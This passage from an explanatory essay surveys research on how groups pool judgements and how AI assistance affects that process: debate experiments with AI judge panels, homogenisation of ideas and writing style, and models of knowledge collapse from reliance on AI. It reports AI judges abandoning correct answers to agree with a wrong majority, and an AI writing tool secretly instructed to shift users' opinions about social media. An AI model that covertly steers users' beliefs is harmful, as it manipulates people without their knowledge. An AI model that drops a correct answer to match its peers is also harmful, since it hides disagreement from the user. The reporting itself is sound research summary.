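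Nor is a central member always harmful. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and 54 estimation tasks. They modelled a centralised group like this:

group estimate = ω × central person's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of all estimates

The weight ω (omega) is zero when everyone has equal influence and one when a single person decides everything. Concentrating influence tended to help when the first estimates included a few huge ones, as in the murders question, and to hurt when they did not. A few extreme guesses can badly distort an average, but a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one, so giving that person extra weight reduces the effect of those guesses.

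A planner can often get the same protection with less risk by using the median, which doesn't depend on who is at the centre. The finding is more useful for groups whose members talk and then act on what they come to believe, with no planner to choose how to combine their estimates.

### Hiring from equally good groups

The managers in the cascade model would have done better if they had shared the results of their trials. *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) shows that a group can lock in an early preference even when its members share everything they observe.

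In Gao and Bai's simulated job market, ten managers repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates and saw whether each hire succeeded. Some managers learned only from their own hires, while others also saw every choice and result in their network. Gao and Bai first ran the simulation with Bayesian agents, simple programs that update their beliefs by the rules of probability and sometimes try uncertain options. They then ran it with agents using the language model GPT-4o, and finally with 2,000 people, who earned bonuses for successful hires.

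When one group of candidates was better, sharing helped managers find it sooner. Total rewards rose by 2.1% for the Bayesian agents, 4.75% for the GPT-4o agents and 17% for people. But when all ten groups were equally good, sharing did not increase rewards for the Bayesian agents or people, and all three kinds of manager concentrated their hiring on a few groups.

| Managers | Rounds of hiring | Learning alone, groups equally good | Sharing results, groups equally good |
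|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 1,000 | Each group got about 10% of hires | A few groups got over 50%, and some got under 1% |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | Each group got 5% to 15% | One group got about 80% |
| People | 50 | Hires were spread more evenly | One group got over half the final hires in 78% of trials |

This happens because managers learn only about the people they hire. Suppose the first few hires from one group happen to fail. If managers keep their results to themselves, only those who made the hires are put off, and the others may still find that the group is as good as any other. If everyone sees the failures, all ten managers may avoid the group, and nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the impression. Isolated managers can also develop unjustified favourites, but their favourites tend to differ, so hires even out across the market.

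The managers have already shared all their private evidence, so more sharing would not solve this problem. They lack evidence about the candidates nobody hired. Gao and Bai found that making the agents explore more, or start with more optimistic beliefs about every group, reduced the concentration but did not remove it. An employer would have little reason to look for the problem, because when all groups are equally good, hiring from a favourite group harms candidates but not the employer.

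*Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the study, adds hiring professionals and reports the same pattern for them. In the earlier version, the GPT-4o agents concentrated their hires the most, but that ranking is less certain than the pattern because the three kinds of manager played different numbers of rounds and the GPT-4o agents worked from summaries the software had prepared. Newer models may also explore more.

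### Arguments between AI models

People in these experiments saw choices, numbers or results. They might recover from a mistake more easily if they also heard the reasons for each side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. One copy defended a true claim about a little-known scientific or technical subject, and the other defended a false one. A judge chose an answer, read the debate and chose again. The judges were either people without expertise in the subject or AI models weaker than the debaters. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a false belief about the general topic.

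People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In a comparison condition, people questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which could be the false one. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hearing both sides seems to have helped people more than hearing one persuasive adviser did.

The models' results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models had less room to improve, since most of them were far more accurate than the people at the start. Even after the debate, people were much less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 at its worst. When the researchers instructed models to hold a general belief about the topic, which was false in half the cases,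 GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly after the debates. The paper's title is too sweeping, because some of the weaker models did correct their judgements.

Carro and colleagues also put AI judges in panels, where they could spread errors to each other. The researchers told each judge what to believe, and after reading the debate the judges discussed it over three rounds. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel was required to agree, dissenters changed their answers 54% of the time. Agreement lowered accuracy in panels where most judges had been told to believe the truth, from 93% before the discussion to 82% after it.

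Dissenters gave way more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%). In panels of seven copies of the same model, the figures were 17% and 9%. A wrong majority could therefore lead the one judge that might have corrected it to abandon the right answer. In panels of different models, wrong dissenters gave way more often than correct ones. With seven judges, 28% of wrong dissenters changed to the right answer, while 11% of correct dissenters gave way. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58% to 64%.

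Mixing the models may not be the whole explanation. The mixed panels included models that had done better than Claude Sonnet 4 in other tests, and the judges also had different demographic personas. With three judges, dissenters' behaviour did not differ statistically significantly between mixed and identical panels. The models were also told what to believe, and a model may defend an assigned belief differently from a mistake it made itself.

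Discussion among a team of AI agents can hide a disagreement that their user could have seen beforehand. Counting the AI judges' separate votes after the debate was significantly more accurate than making them agree. The effect was milder in people, whose discussions after a debate didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A vote among people who had read the debate but not discussed it was 62.5% accurate.

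### An assistant at the centre

Many people now ask an assistant to summarise a long discussion instead of reading it themselves. If everyone in a group reads the same summary, the assistant is in the same position as the best-connected person in Becker's centralised networks. It takes in everyone's opinions and influences all those opinions, even if it never gives one of its own.

Suppose a hundred flu analysts post notes, and their estimates average 1,000 patients. Three of the notes are long and detailed, with estimates that average 1,200. The assistant gives these notes extra weight and reports that the analysts expect about 1,100, halfway between the two averages. If every analyst then moves a third of the way towards 1,100, the group's average rises to 1,033. The three detailed notes now make up 19% of the weight in that average, up from 3%.

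The assistant hasn't invented anything, and the extra influence would be useful if the three authors knew more than the rest, but writing a long note is weak evidence of that. Different assistants might also favour the same notes if, for example, they all give more weight to confident or well-organised writing. The analysts couldn't notice this from the summary alone.

An accurate summary can cause problems too. If the assistant had correctly reported the average as 1,000, the group's average would have stayed the same, but the estimates would have moved closer together. In the Zurich experiment, the truth ended up further from the centre of a group's estimates when students saw only the average than when they saw everyone's figures. A summary that gives the range and the main reasons for disagreement should do less harm than a single number, although the experiment tested figures, not written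 summaries.

For choices between two options, a summary can keep a cascade going. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, managers need to know only how many more people chose one option than the other, not the order in which they chose. An assistant that reports "all 22 hospitals chose A" therefore gives a newcomer enough information to join the cascade. A newcomer who doesn't realise that most of the 22 were following others will also greatly overestimate the strength of this evidence. Traders face a similar problem when they infer news from each other's trades.

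The same assistant could break the cascade by reporting the managers' trial results, which nobody could see from their choices. Suppose 9 of the 22 trials favoured A and 13 favoured B. If each trial is right two thirds of the time and their errors are independent, B's lead of four makes it 16 times as likely as A to be the better system. The next manager should choose B even if their own trial favours A.

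To do this, the assistant needs a record of what people observed before they learned what others had chosen. People who have joined a cascade may not remember evidence that went against it, or may not want to admit ignoring it. The errors in the trials must also be independent. If all 22 managers asked the same AI model to interpret their results, a surplus of four could come from one repeated mistake. The assistant's own opinion is a poor substitute for the trials, since a model trained on what people have written may only repeat what most of them already believed.

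The timing of public information also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that once a cascade has begun, public information benefits everyone who has yet to choose, because the choices they see no longer add evidence. Before anyone has chosen, weak public information can leave some people worse off, because it can make the first choices less informative to those who follow. An assistant that gives every manager a rough recommendation on the first day could therefore start a cascade that a report of the managers' trials would later have to break.

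## How AI assistance narrows the range of ideas

Cascades and shared errors harm a group by leading it to a wrong answer. Agreement can also harm a group looking for new ideas, even when its members agree on a good one, because the group needs them to try different things.

### Searching and estimating

Suppose the health service asks ten analysts for ways to keep flu patients out of hospital, and can run a small trial of each proposal. Each distinct idea has an independent 20% chance of working. If the analysts bring ten different ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they bring ten versions of one idea, which all work or all fail, the chance is 20%, and nine of the ten trials are wasted.

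Now suppose an assistant improves every proposal, so that each idea has a 30% chance of working.

| Different ideas among the ten proposals | At least one works, without AI | At least one works, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |
| 7 | 79% | 92% |
| 10 | 89% | 97% |

The assistant improves every analyst's proposal. But if the analysts would have brought ten different ideas without it, the health service gains only if they still bring at least seven with it.

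When a group is estimating a number rather than searching for ideas, agreement does no harm if the estimate is right, as when ten analysts all forecast 1,000 admissions and 1,000 patients arrive. A searching group benefits from unusual attempts that an estimating group would want to leave out, because an idea that fails wastes only its trial, while a wild forecast can ruin the average.

When ideas vary in quality instead of simply working or failing, the group's result depends on its best attempt. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of several attempts has an expected quality of:

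average quality + c × √(1 − ρ) × standard deviation

Here ρ is the correlation between the quality of two attempts, and c is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. Suppose an assistant raises average quality by half a standard deviation but also makes the attempts more alike. If the attempts were previously uncorrelated, ten searchers still gain as long as ρ stays below about 0.54, but a hundred gain only if it stays below about 0.36, because a larger group loses more when its attempts become alike.

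All this assumes that the group can test its ideas and recognise the best one. A committee that picks a proposal at random would usually do better with ten copies of a good idea than with one brilliant idea and nine poor ones.

It also matters whether people converge on ideas, style or beliefs. Two analysts who both propose a vaccination van, one in a terse memo and the other in a chatty email, share an idea but not a style, and neither has to believe that the van would work. Of the three, convergence on ideas is the kind that wastes trials. But researchers often measure the diversity of style and ideas together, and a fall in one is weak evidence of a fall in the other.

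### Better stories, more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some writers, chosen at random, worked alone, while others could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

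Offering writers one idea raised their stories' novelty ratings by 5.4%, and offering five raised them by 8.1%. Ratings of usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story was, rose by 3.7% with one idea and 9.0% with five. Writers who scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most, while those who scored highest gained very little.

Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to compare the stories with each other. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Texts on similar subjects get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

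Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the others in its group as the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of the others, multiplied by 100. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The assisted stories were also more similar to the AI's ideas than the unaided stories were, which suggests that the writers converged on ideas and not just on phrasing.

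The experiment doesn't show whether the best story in each group got better or worse, which would matter to a publisher looking for one book. Since the most creative writers gained little, the AI may have improved the typical story more than the best one. The University of Exeter press release *AI found to boost individual creativity* points out that writers who learn that their AI-assisted work gets better ratings will want to use AI more, which could make stories even more alike.

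### The pooled evidence

Most later experiments have also found that AI assistance narrows the range of ideas. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334, meaning that AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

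That effect is small, and publication bias did not explain it. It was larger when people had to solve a defined problem than when they could answer almost anything. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transport as an example of a defined problem and thinking up uses for a paperclip as an example of an open one. This is bad news for the health service, because keeping flu patients out of hospital is much more like improving public transport.

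De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect continues in later tasks after people stop using AI. They found signs of it outside laboratories too, in studies comparing essays and artworks made before and after AI tools became common. Both findings rest on few studies, and differences between the two periods can have other causes. The review defines homogenisation as a loss of variety in meaning, so it is mainly evidence about ideas. But many of the studies measured meaning with embeddings, which have weaknesses.

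### Asking different models

The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment all used the same model, so their writing might have stayed varied if each had used a different one. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Their main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer.

Wenger and Kenett compared respondents' answers on three tests. The first asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, the second gives a starting word and asks for a chain of associations, and the third asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. They measured the distance between two respondents' answers as one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings of those answers.

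| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people. They did slightly better on the tests of unusual uses and unrelated words, and slightly worse on the test of associations. Judging each model alone would have given no reason to expect their answers to be so similar.

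Part of the difference on the first test came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the distance was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, so the gap shrank by about half but was still substantial. Five models from Meta's Llama family were barely more alike than models from different developers. Similarly, models from the same developer often share only a few more errors than models from different developers do.

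These gaps are much larger than the pooled effect of 0.334, but Wenger and Kenett compared models with people, while de Rooij and Biskjaer compared people who used AI with people who did not. Users reject some suggestions and change others, so their work should converge less than the models' raw answers. Wenger and Kenett's results show that the models had similar ideas, but only suggest what would happen to the ideas of people who relied on them.

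### Chatbots and web pages

People also use assistants to find out what is already known. To combine existing facts in a new way, they need access to a wide range of them. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the variety of claims in chatbot answers and ordinary web pages.

They asked 27 language models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Another model split the answers into about 70 million separate claims. Software then put two claims in the same cluster if each implied the other, so that two wordings of one fact would count once. Finally, the researchers calculated a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species, called Hill–Shannon diversity:

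diversity = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims that belong to a given cluster. If four clusters each contain a quarter of the claims, the diversity is 4. If one contains 70% and the other three contain 10% each, the diversity is only 2.6, because most readers would keep seeing the same claim.

The first 40 Google results for each topic had an average diversity of 3,110. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621. Google was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15.7% less varied than Google. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), confuses the two figures and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied.

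Both figures understate the gap for most of the models because they compare Google with the best one. Wright and colleagues estimate that a typical model answering from memory scored about 940, less than a third of Google's figure. Giving the model passages from web pages raised the estimate to about 1,600, but that benefit depends on people continuing to write varied pages. The gain also differed between countries and was among the largest for topics linked to the United States.

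Larger models produced less varied output than smaller ones, but newer models were generally more varied than older ones. Wright and colleagues see the second trend as evidence against the common view that variety is low and not improving.

The comparison describes what a population could learn, and no single person reads 200 answers or 40 web pages on one topic. It also counts false claims, so some of Google's extra variety may be error. The clustering missed about 14% of the claims that belonged in a cluster. If it missed a larger share on web pages than in the answers, because many authors word the same fact differently, Google's score would be too high. The study shows a narrower range of information, which could narrow people's ideas and beliefs, but it didn't measure whether that happens.

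### What similarity scores miss

Embeddings give a single number for how alike two texts are, and people don't always agree with it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated how similar 90 pairs of AI responses were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of meaning and no significant correlation with their ratings of form. Matching the responses sentence by sentence raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

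One reason is that two answers to the same question are bound to share a subject. Qiu and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the distance between different models' answers with the distance between repeated answers from one model:

normalised similarity = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The random distance comes from pairs of responses drawn from all prompts and models. A score of 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model do. For 18 recent models, the score was 0.91 when measured with embeddings but 0.34 when measured by shared wording, so the models were mostly making similar points in different words.

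Trends over time also depend on the measure. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models in five families fell by 10%, while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Each model's answers to the same prompt became more alike on most measures. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that newer models are more varied, because Qiu's group repeated the same prompt and Wright's group used 200 different ones. A newer model may repeat itself more when users ask the same thing but respond more to differences in how they ask.

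*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, which argued that language models give such similar answers to open-ended questions that they form an "artificial hivemind". Schaeffer and colleagues object that the 2025 paper compared these answers with responses to unrelated prompts, which would make almost any set of answers to one question look uniform. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to show that there isn't one. Their objection is weaker against Wenger and Kenett, who compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions.

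When the health service is searching for ideas, it needs to know which ones would succeed or fail together. Text similarity is only a rough guide to this, and even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would not be enough. A vaccination van for schools and one for care homes are similar ideas, but one might work and the other fail. Two very different schemes might both fail because they need the same nurses.

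### Groups that kept their variety

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from an experiment in which a group's best attempt could be scored. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite", and after each guess saw a score for how close its meaning was to the target. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and players in each round saw the best guess so far. Some games had only human players, some had only copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some mixed the two.

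| Players | Average best score in a game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI | 119.8 | 102.1 to 137.4 |
| People working alone | 113.8 | 96.8 to 130.9 |
| People in groups | 113.2 | 96.4 to 129.9 |
| AI only | 94.8 | 79.0 to 110.6 |

The AI-only groups improved quickly at first and then got stuck among related words. For "compass", many of their guesses were musical instruments. Mixed groups' guesses were about as varied as those of human groups. When Li and colleagues averaged the best score from every round, mixed groups did significantly better than all the others. Their lead in the best score of a whole game is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap widely.

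Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 produced no significant improvement over Gemini alone, so adding people helped more than adding a second model. The AI's role probably mattered too. It took its own turns in the game, and people didn't know that any guesses came from AI, whereas most writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment began with an AI suggestion. A group may keep more variety when AI adds its own attempts than when it gives everyone else a starting point, although these two experiments differ in too many ways to prove this.

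### Prompts and training

Users can also ask for more unusual answers. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and original, and promised them $200 for the highest score on a creativity test. This raised the average distance between models on the unusual-uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about 42% of the gap with people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the improvement may have come simply from changing the instructions. Dolan reports that when the researchers made the models' word choices more random, the models produced nonsense.

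Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raises measured variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts designed to move models away from obvious ideas. The prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still produced similar ideas, with a heavy bias towards digital technology.

Prompting an assistant for several different ideas can give each user more variety without making the group's ideas more varied. If ten analysts at a health service each ask for ten different ideas and receive much the same list, they may all choose the same idea because it looks best. The health service would do better to ask each analyst to start from something the others don't know, such as the fact that a particular seaside town fills with elderly visitors in January.

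Developers could try to change the models themselves. Qiu and colleagues followed two open training processes and found that models' answers became more alike in meaning when developers trained them to produce responses that people prefer. During that stage, the average embedding distance between the models fell from 0.252 to 0.172. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on homogenisation, describes DARLING, a method that rewards a model for variety as well as quality. If the usual rewards are part of the cause, rewarding variety is a more direct remedy than prompting, and it would also reach users who never think to ask for something unusual.

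### Style, beliefs and the wish to be different

The evidence about style is separate, and in some ways stronger. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers and social media posts. When language models polished or rewrote texts, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, but the core content stayed the same. Scimex's summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), adds that variety in published writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT arrived. The timing alone can't prove that ChatGPT caused the drop, but the rewriting tests show models can have this effect.

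A hundred analysts who all use AI to tidy their prose could therefore sound alike and still propose a hundred different things. This would do little harm to the health service's search for ideas, but the writing might reveal less about the analysts. Scimex reports that the researchers were less accurate at inferring writers' personal traits after AI had edited the text.

Some scholars expect people to resist becoming alike. 刘 reports the argument that culture is resilient because people want to be distinctive, especially when they fear that readers will mistake their work for a machine's. Many writers already avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. But in an article from USC Dornsife, Sourati suggests that even people who don't use language models may feel they have to write like those who do, because that style comes to seem more credible.

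Writers who want to be distinctive will probably find it easier to avoid a common style than common ideas. A writer can recognise a stock phrase after seeing it a few times and delete it, but this doesn't make the underlying idea any less common. It is much harder to notice that thousands of strangers have received the same plot or flu scheme, because they received it in private chats.

Beliefs are harder still to observe, and few of these studies measured them. In an experiment discussed by the information scientist Mor Naaman, researchers secretly instructed an AI writing tool to favour or oppose social media. The tool changed what people wrote, and its influence on their opinions was still visible weeks later. This shows that an assistant can shift beliefs in a chosen direction. If most users had the same tool with the same leaning, their beliefs would tend to converge, much as people's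 decisions did after talking to a chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Tools with opposite leanings could instead move users' beliefs further apart.

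## How reliance on AI can deplete shared knowledge

Developers train AI models largely on text that people have made public. An assistant's answers are already less varied than web pages on the same topics, and both could deteriorate if people stop adding to the web. The flu analysts would face a small version of this problem if they lost the ward managers' reports.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe how such losses could happen. In the first, good AI advice leads people to learn less for themselves, so they pass less on. In the second, people share as much as before, but the AI trains on opinions it has already influenced. The observations, mostly from a website for programmers, test only some of the papers' assumptions.

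### Learning as a by-product

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the fact that people working on a specific problem often learn something general too. An analyst who works out why flu hit one hospital hard learns about that hospital and also a little about flu. The health service pays for the knowledge about the hospital. The knowledge about flu mostly benefits other people, so the analyst ignores that benefit when deciding how hard to work. Economists call such a benefit an externality.

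In the model, everyone faces a general question, such as how this year's flu behaves, and a question about their own case, such as what that means for one hospital. In its simplest version, a person earns 1 if both answers are within one unit of the truth, and otherwise nothing. Four quantities determine what happens:

- X is the precision of the general knowledge that everyone shares. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.
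- Y is the precision of a person's knowledge about their own case.
- e is the effort the person puts into learning, which costs eᵅ/α, with α above 1.
- τ (tau) is the precision of the AI's advice about the person's own case.

Effort and AI advice both add to Y. Only effort adds to X, and X also loses value over time because the world changes:

1 / next period's X = 1 / (X + public learning) + drift

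Suppose the drift is 0.25 and X is 2. Public learning must then add 2 units each period to keep X steady, since 1/(2 + 2) + 0.25 = 1/2. If learning falls to 1 unit per period, X drops to 1.71 in the next period and eventually settles at 1.56.

In the model, though, learning would fall below 1 unit. Knowledge of one's own case is worthless without general knowledge, so when the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks, effort to learn becomes less rewarding and people cut back again. AI advice can start this process because someone who already has a good answer gains less from working one out.

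### When knowledge collapses

Acemoglu and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that general knowledge eventually falls to zero. The AI's advice about individual cases stays accurate, but nobody can use it. In their model, collapse is possible only if effort responds very strongly to its reward, with an elasticity ε above 4. This elasticity, ε = 1/(α − 1), is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%.

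When the stock X is already small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power ε/2, where ε is the elasticity. The two exponents are equal when ε is 4, which is where the number 4 comes from. If the stock halves, the required effort falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort only halves, and the stock recovers.

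Even when ε is above 4, the outcome depends on the AI's accuracy. Below a certain accuracy threshold, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough of it. Above the threshold, general knowledge collapses regardless of how much the society starts with.

More accurate advice can do harm without causing a collapse. The table shows long-run results from the model's equations, using invented numbers and an elasticity of 1. Drift is again 0.25, and people start with a precision of 0.5 about their own case. Each unit of effort adds 1 to a person's own precision and, pooled across everyone, 10 to the public stock.

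| Precision of AI advice | Effort | General question right | Own case right | Payoff after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 86% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 80% | 80% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 72% | 89% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 57% | 97% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.0006 | 30% | 99.6% | 0.30 |

The payoff is highest at an intermediate level of AI accuracy. At a precision of 8, people are worse off than they would be if nobody had AI, but no one would gain by giving it up alone, because the shared stock of knowledge would be just as small.

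Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator could help by adding random noise to AI advice. If shared knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first withhold the advice until that knowledge recovered. Companies would have little reason to make their own products less accurate, and rival countries would have little reason to agree to it. The other remedy in the model is to pool what people learn more widely, which always raises the payoff and doesn't require anyone to make an AI worse.

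### An AI that trains on its own influence

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, leave effort out. In their model, people start with one piece of private information each and then repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to. An AI trains on everyone's opinions and feeds back a summary, which people include in their averages:

new opinion = (1 − β) × average of neighbours' opinions + β × AI's summary

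new summary = ρ × old summary + (1 − ρ) × current opinions, in the AI's training mix

β (beta) is how much a person relies on the AI. A low ρ means the AI updates quickly. Everyone eventually settles on one opinion, and the learning gap is that opinion's distance from the plain average of all the initial information.

Suppose 200 city analysts estimate 900 patients on average and 100 rural analysts estimate 1,200, so the plain average of all 300 estimates is 1,000. Analysts are five times as likely to listen to someone from their own group as to someone from the other. A city analyst therefore gives city opinions 10/11 of the weight, and a rural analyst gives rural opinions 5/7. Without AI, they all settle on 972, which leaves a learning gap of 28.

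The example now adds an AI whose training mix is two thirds city and one third rural, matching the population. Rural analysts give it 90% of the weight and city analysts give it 10%. It updates quickly, with ρ = 0.1.

| Round | City opinion | Rural opinion | AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 1,200 | none yet |
| 1 | 927 | 1,114 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 950 | 1,006 | 991 |
| 3 | 959 | 991 | 971 |
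| Long run | 965 | 965 | 965 |

The AI's first summary is exactly right. Rural analysts give up their high estimates to follow it, while city analysts keep listening mainly to each other. When the AI retrains, the high rural estimates that balanced the city's low ones are gone. Its summary falls, and the rural analysts lower their estimates again. The group ends up further from 1,000 than it would have been without AI, even though the training mix was fair throughout.

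The result depends on who relies on the AI and how fast the AI updates. The next table shows the final opinion for the same training mix, with ρ = 0.1 for the fast AI and ρ = 0.9 for the slow one.

| Weight on the AI | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups 50% | 990 | 997 |
| City 10%, rural 90% | 965 | 986 |
| City 90%, rural 10% | 1,012 | 1,003 |

A slow AI preserves more of the initial information, so it improves on 972 in all three cases. Acemoglu and colleagues proved a general version of this. They looked for training mixes that reduce the learning gap for every pattern of reliance and every degree of segregation within a given range. Almost no mix does so if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, but a range of mixes does if it updates more slowly. A mix fails this test if it does harm in even one case, so a fast AI can fail it and still help in others, as it did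 in two of the three cases above.

Slow updating also preserves a bad training mix. If 90% of the AI's data came from the city and both groups gave the AI half the weight, the analysts would settle on 945 with the fast AI and 934 with the slow one. When both groups rely on the AI equally and one is twice as large, the result is worse than with no AI if more than 80% of the training data comes from the larger group. Giving the smaller group extra weight doesn't reliably fix this, because it can overcorrect.

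### One AI for everything

The second paper also compares one global AI with several local ones. Suppose city analysts have first-hand information about staffing in large hospitals, and rural analysts have first-hand information about ambulance journeys. Each local AI trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that local AIs improve learning on both topics, and that replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

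The global AI uses the same training mix for every topic, so giving city analysts more weight on staffing also gives rural analysts less weight on ambulances. The table shows how much of the final opinion comes from the group that knows the topic, which would ideally be 100%. It uses the same fast updating speed as earlier. Both groups give the global AI a weight of 50%, while the local AIs get 50% from the informed group and 30% from the other.

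| | City topic | Rural topic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 24% |
| One global AI | 70% | 30% |
| Two local AIs | 91% | 69% |

Two assumptions favor the local AIs. First, people who know nothing about a topic start with an estimate of zero, which the global AI treats like any other opinion. Real people can say that they don't know, although in the film experiments, access to AI made them much less willing to. Second, the global AI can't change its mix from topic to topic, whereas a language model may give more weight to ambulance crews when the question is about ambulances. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against using one fixed mix for everything than against large AI systems in general.

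### Whether AI adds to public knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the first model identifies a real externality, but object that it divides knowledge into fixed types and leaves no room for new skills that AI may create. They also point out that people have raised similar alarms since Socrates worried about writing. Their most serious objection is to the model's assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to all biologists. In 2026, AI systems also settled long-open mathematical problems, often with proofs that a computer could check.

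In one extension of the original paper's model, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. The stock of knowledge can then never reach zero, but it still shrinks as advice becomes more accurate. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, concludes that public knowledge will erode unless AI's contribution is very strong.

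But if AI makes a moderate contribution to public knowledge, people can be better off even while that knowledge erodes. Suppose that in the earlier example AI adds 1 unit of precision to the public stock each period, less than 40% of what people contributed when they had no AI. As the precision of its advice rises from 0 to 8, the share of general questions people get right still falls, from 88% to 79%, but their payoff rises at every step in the table, from 0.51 to 0.79.

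Whether AI contributes that much probably varies by field. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce new knowledge most easily where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. A machine can't check a ward manager's observation that older patients put off coming to hospital until after a holiday, and someone has to notice the pattern first. AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it could replace the ward manager's reports.

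AI can also make people's own knowledge easier to share, for example by helping a programmer turn a quick fix into instructions for others. In another extension of the model that includes this effect, accurate advice still depletes knowledge unless the pooling of people's knowledge improves fast enough. Kallel and El Louadi argue that which of the two effects is stronger is an empirical question.

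The paper also proposes a test of the theory, which predicts that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. Such a decline would be worth watching for, but it wouldn't test the original equations, which hold the accuracy of AI advice constant.

### How far people cut back

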